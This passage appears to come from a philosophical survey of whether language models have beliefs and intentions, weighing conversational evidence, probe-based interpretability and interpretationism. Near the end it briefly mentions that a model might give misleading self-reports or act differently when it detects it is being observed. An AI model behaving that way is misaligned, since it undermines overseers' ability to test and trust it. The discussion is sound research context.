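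They suggest two replies. Each conversation might involve a separate agent with its own beliefs and desires, so an agent playing chess need not share the goals of one writing poetry. Or the model might have one stable goal, such as pleasing the user, and say different things to different people without believing all of them. The second reply is hard to test by conversation alone, because any inconsistency could be explained as a lie. An inner state that stayed the same while the answers changed would be better evidence for it.

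Goldstein and Levinstein also consider an argument by the philosopher Grace Helton, which resembles the strong normative test. Helton argues that a believer ought to give up a belief given strong evidence against it, and that anyone who ought to do something must be able to do it. A state that a system cannot revise is therefore not a belief. A trained model's weights do not change during a conversation, but Goldstein and Levinstein reply that its activations do, as when it learns a new task from a few examples. The model could therefore have beliefs that exist only while it is processing a conversation, even if what its weights store does not count as belief.

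### Cappelen and Dever start with conversation

Cappelen and Dever (2025), in *Going Whole Hog*, think such investigations begin in the wrong place. They argue as follows:

1. We can observe that ChatGPT understands questions and answers them.
2. Anything that reliably answers questions about a subject knows something about it.
3. Anything that knows something also believes it.
4. So ChatGPT has beliefs.

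Answering a question is also an action, and actions normally involve intentions and goals. Through further steps like these, they conclude that ChatGPT is a full linguistic and cognitive agent. They think it is reasonable to infer knowledge from answers unless something counts against it, as a teacher does when concluding from a test that a pupil knows some geography. They do not claim that answering a question logically guarantees knowledge.

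Cappelen and Dever defend the starting point by arguing that we do not normally need a theory of a thing to recognise it. To find out whether Nora speaks Mandarin, we get a Mandarin speaker to talk to her. We can do this even though linguists still disagree about what a language is. Similarly, Cappelen and Dever think that if aliens landed and started answering our questions and telling jokes, it would be silly and cruel to dissect them before accepting that they understood English.

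They also reject the objection that a language model is just a system for predicting text. A hundred-dollar bill is dyed linen and cotton, but it doesn't follow that it has no value. Likewise, describing a model's mechanism doesn't settle whether the model also understands. This is a good reply to anyone whose whole argument is that description, but it doesn't work against Grzankowski, who examines the mechanism to find out whether meaning plays a role in it.

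#### How reliable are our observations?

People's success at recognising minds in the past is weak evidence of how well they can judge language models. Cappelen and Dever claim that people are well over 99 per cent reliable at telling things with minds from things without them, and people do rarely treat a refrigerator as a thinker or a neighbour as an object. But until recently, everything that could hold a long, sensible conversation was a person, so someone who detected only fluent conversation would have judged neighbours and refrigerators as accurately as someone who detected minds. Language models are the first common case of something that might converse fluently without having a mind.

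In a note, Cappelen and Dever admit a version of this problem: if we recognised minds only by recognising people, we should not expect to be good at recognising minds that are not in people. They reply that we readily attribute thoughts to fictional creatures whose bodies are nothing like ours. But a storyteller can stipulate that a talking cloud has thoughts, and readers cannot be wrong to accept this.

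Their example of the aliens is persuasive partly because we assume that nobody trained the aliens to reproduce our conversations. If we learned that they had spent years practising how to continue intercepted English messages, that practice might explain their fluency, and we would have reason to investigate further. We could do so without dissecting them, by asking them to use their English for something the messages didn't cover.

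Cappelen and Dever also argue that people mean what they say about chatbots. Someone who says her refrigerator is angry will take it back if you ask whether refrigerators can get angry, but someone who says ChatGPT told her how to get from Heathrow to central London will stand by it and add details. However, she would also insist that her satellite navigation told her to turn left, and few people infer from this that it has beliefs. Her refusal to take the statement back shows that she means something literal by "told", but that meaning may be too weak to support Cappelen and Dever's argument.

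They observe that ChatGPT corrects its mistakes. If it says that John McDowell wrote *The Varieties of Reference* and you tell it that Gareth Evans did, it acknowledges the mistake and thanks you. Like the change from 381 to 391, this is weak evidence unless the model also rejects false corrections, such as the claim that Frege wrote the book.

### What an inner reading leaves open

Most attempts to find beliefs inside a model use probes. A probe is a small classifier trained to predict some feature of the input, such as whether a sentence is true, from the model's activations alone. In *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, a draft from May, Friedman and Duede (2026) argue that probe results are too fragile to identify beliefs unless researchers also study what the model does in a wide range of situations.

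In 2024, Herrmann and Levinstein proposed four conditions for an inner state to count as a belief. Suppose a model has a state that seems to represent that the milk is sour. States of this sort should usually be accurate. This one should cohere with others, such as that the milk is unsafe to drink. The model should represent truth in the same way across subjects, whether milk or geography. And it should use the state, for example when it advises someone to throw the milk away.

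A probe can go wrong even on accuracy. In one case, a probe trained on affirmative sentences failed once the sentences contained "not". Later work by Bürger and colleagues suggests an explanation, which is that models have two relevant directions. One tracks truth in general. The other tracks truth in affirmative sentences but points the opposite way in negative ones. If we write 1 and −1 for the two ends of each direction, four sentences about milk would look like this:

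| Sentence | True? | General direction | Direction that reverses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Milk is white | yes | 1 | 1 |
| Milk is blue | no | −1 | −1 |
| Milk is not blue | yes | 1 | −1 |
| Milk is not white | no | −1 | 1 |

The two directions agree on the first two sentences, so a probe trained only on such sentences could rely on either. If it relies on the direction that reverses, it will misclassify both negative sentences. Researchers can fix this by training the probe on negative sentences too, but other confusions remain. For example, experts accept most of the sentences that a researcher labels as true, so the probe may have found the model's representation of expert opinion.

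#### Belief or acceptance?

Friedman and Duede mainly worry that a state could meet all four conditions and still not be a belief. The philosopher Michael Bratman distinguished believing something from accepting it, which means treating it as settled for some practical purpose. Suppose Ana thinks the milk is probably fine, but she has guests coming and does not want to risk making them ill. She accepts that it is off and buys more. When she is alone the next day, she drinks it. Her belief stayed the same while her acceptance changed with the stakes.

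Like beliefs, acceptances guide action, fit together fairly well and occur in many areas of life. To tell the two apart, we have to vary the stakes and the evidence separately and see what changes. Friedman and Duede doubt that current probes can distinguish them, because probes are trained on labelled sentences and nobody has worked out how to label sentences for belief rather than acceptance.

Friedman and Duede raise a similar problem for intentions. When a model writes a rhyming couplet, it may settle on "hat" as the last word while the alternative "cat" still affects how it writes the line. Williams took this as evidence that the model is not committed to "hat" in the way a person with an intention would be. Friedman and Duede reply that people often carry out one plan while keeping another available, so the finding fits both the hypothesis that the model has an intention and the hypothesis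 that it doesn't.

Friedman and Duede base their broader approach on a 2017 argument about neuroscience by Krakauer and colleagues, who doubted that anyone could discover flight by studying a single ostrich feather. Biologists have to see birds fly before they can ask what feathers contribute. For language models, Friedman and Duede propose varying the prompt, the training, the available tools and the length of the conversation. They want severe tests, which a system would almost certainly fail if it lacked the ability in question.

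Friedman and Duede do not claim that the right behaviour amounts to belief. One of their examples is *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (2025), by J. Geng and colleagues, who asked models about matters such as banning single-use plastics and observed whether they chose disposable or reusable utensils. Reading and debating changed both the models' stated views and their choices. Friedman and Duede point out that one can report this without saying that the models have beliefs. Such a report is enough for someone deciding whether to trust a model after a long debate, but it does not settle whether the model has beliefs.

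### New names and missing intentions

Interpretationism is the view that a system has beliefs, desires and intentions if they best explain its behaviour. Dennett's is the best-known version. In *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (2024), Lederman and Mahowald apply interpretationism to a problem about names. On one view, a language model is like a library, and its output means something only because it comes from text that people wrote. This view can explain how many new sentences have meaning, since their words already had meanings. But suppose you describe two stray cats to a chatbot, and it names the grey one Marbles and says that Marbles should see a vet. Nobody in the training text used "Marbles" for this cat, so the name cannot have inherited its reference from that text.

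Interpretationists hold that if the hypothesis that the model intends to talk about the grey cat explains its behaviour well, then it has that intention, and "Marbles" refers to the cat. Lederman and Mahowald stress that interpretationism allows very simple creatures to have such attitudes and requires neither consciousness nor intelligence. A defender of the library view could reply that the name refers to the cat only once you accept it, so your intention determines what it refers to. This reply is less plausible if the model writes a long report, with many new names, that nobody reads until later.

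Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue in the other direction. They deny that language models have the intentions that meaning requires, and conclude that a model does not mean anything by what it writes. Anyone who accepts the link between meaning and intention can argue from new names to intentions or from missing intentions to a lack of meaning, so settling the dispute requires independent evidence about whether models have these intentions. Goldstein and Levinstein point out that denying that models have communicative intentions is already a sceptical position about their psychology. They also separate the question of meaning from the question of mind, using the example of someone who reads French sentences aloud without knowing French. We can ask whether his sentences mean anything without doubting that he has beliefs and desires.

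In *Talking About Large Language Models* (2022), the computer scientist Murray Shanahan urged caution about words like "knows" and "believes". If you ask a model who first walked on the Moon, he wrote, you are really asking which words are likely to come next, given the statistics of human text. He accepted "it knows" as a convenient shorthand but worried that people would take it literally. In *Role Play with Large Language Models* (2023), he and two colleagues suggested describing a chatbot as playing a character. We can then say what the character believes without crediting the model with human traits it lacks. This allows ordinary psychological words that he had treated warily in the earlier paper, but it still separates the character from the system that produces it.

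### Can behaviour alone exclude the look-up table?

An interpretationist who wants to exclude Block's table has to say why intentions do not best explain its behaviour. The table could also contain the name Marbles and every suitable remark about the cat, and we could predict those remarks by assuming that the table intended to talk about her. Replying that the list of stored strings explains the remarks better would make structure part of the criterion, because that explanation mentions inner workings. By the same standard, a complete account of your nerve cells might explain your behaviour better than your beliefs do. If we allow only explanations in terms of beliefs and desires, the table meets the criterion as well as you do.

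Even severe tests of behaviour cannot rule out Block's look-up table, because he stipulates that it passes every conversational test. They can rule out tables that somebody could build, because a long enough conversation would be a severe test for any such table, as Shieber's calculations about storage show.

Cappelen and Dever can deny that the table has beliefs because they do not hold the behaviour-only view. They say that they are not functionalists, who define mental states by what those states do, and that linguistic behaviour is only evidence of mental states. If we find Jones standing over a corpse with a knife, we conclude that he is the murderer, and the mere possibility that he is innocent should not change our minds. Similarly, they argue, the possibility of Block's table should not make us doubt that a chatbot understands us. To raise a real doubt, a sceptic would have to identify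 what the table lacks and show that language models lack it too.

This seems right about bare possibilities. But we had a reason to suspect that a model had stored many of its answers, because its training text contained answers to a vast number of questions. Likewise, if Jones had an identical twin in the house, we would look for fingerprints. Experiments on models' inner workings have weakened the suspicion of stored answers by showing that models answer correctly after researchers exchange an inner representation. Cappelen and Dever can welcome this result as further evidence, but it shows that inner workings can support their conclusion as well as threaten it.

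### Can anyone find a belief without relying on behaviour?

Goldstein and Levinstein think the question of belief is easier for representationalists, who hold that a belief is an inner state with the right content and the right role. They say we have limited evidence of how language models behave but perfect access to their insides. But we can have access to every number in a network without knowing what the numbers represent. For instance, the states of the adding network could equally have been used for multiplication if the symbols had been relabelled.

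Some of the missing information can come from the system's inputs. If a state occurs whenever the input describes sour milk, and only then, that is evidence about the state's content, and researchers can collect it without reading the output. Training history may narrow down the content further, but that history includes behaviour, because training kept the state for its effects on the model's predictions.

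A belief also needs more than content, since the same content, that the milk is sour, can occur in a fear, a supposition or a story. A state counts as a belief because of how it affects reasoning and action, which researchers usually test by changing the state and watching the output. Even in the Othello experiment, the evidence that the model used its inner board was that it chose different moves when researchers changed that board.

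So it seems that nobody can identify beliefs in an unfamiliar system without some evidence of what it does. This doesn't mean that a belief is just a pattern in behaviour, or that every belief shows in behaviour. Suppose researchers had found an internal state that predicted what a model did about milk in hundreds of situations, whether the stakes were high or low and whether or not the model had a reason to mislead anyone. If the model then said that some milk was fresh while the state indicated that it was sour, the researchers could reasonably conclude that the model believed it was sour. They would have learned to read the state from the model's earlier behaviour, as we learn to read a new thermometer by comparing it with known temperatures.

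A reading of this kind would be most useful where behaviour is least reliable. Friedman and Duede acknowledge that a model's reports about itself are often misleading and that a model might act differently when it detects that someone is observing it. In that case, more tests might only produce more of the same misleading behaviour. Friedman and Duede do not reject research on inner workings, and say they differ from Cappelen and Dever on this point. By their account, Cappelen and Dever argue that such research is neither necessary nor sufficient for finding mental states, and imagine a module that governs a brain's behaviour but is not part of its circuits of nerve cells. Someone who recorded only the firing of nerve cells would never find it. But the module is a hidden mechanism that explains what the brain does, so the example supports looking beyond nerve cells more than it supports giving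 up research on inner workings.

### Disagreements about belief and disagreements about evidence

We can separate the two kinds of disagreement by imagining a machine that passes every test of behaviour but turns out to be a look-up table. Grzankowski would conclude that it had never been thinking. Interpretationists would say that it had beliefs all along and that we had learned something surprising about how it was built. Since they agree about everything the machine does and contains, they disagree about what belief is.

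Cappelen and Dever could agree with Grzankowski about this machine, but they disagree with him about what to think before anyone examines its inner workings. He holds that conversation is weak evidence when we know so little about how a system resembles us, while they hold that it is strong evidence unless someone gives us a specific reason for doubt. Goldstein and Levinstein differ from Friedman and Duede in a similar way. Neither pair defines belief by behaviour alone, but Goldstein and Levinstein expect to learn more from a model's inner workings, and Friedman and Duede from varied tests.

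Further research could settle much of this. If inner readings reliably predicted what models did in new situations, Friedman and Duede would have less reason to call those readings fragile. If researchers kept finding that models which talk sensibly about a subject rely on rules like the one that removes repeated names, sceptics would have the specific evidence that Cappelen and Dever ask them for. Either result would change a convinced interpretationist's mind only if it showed that a model would behave differently from how she had expected.
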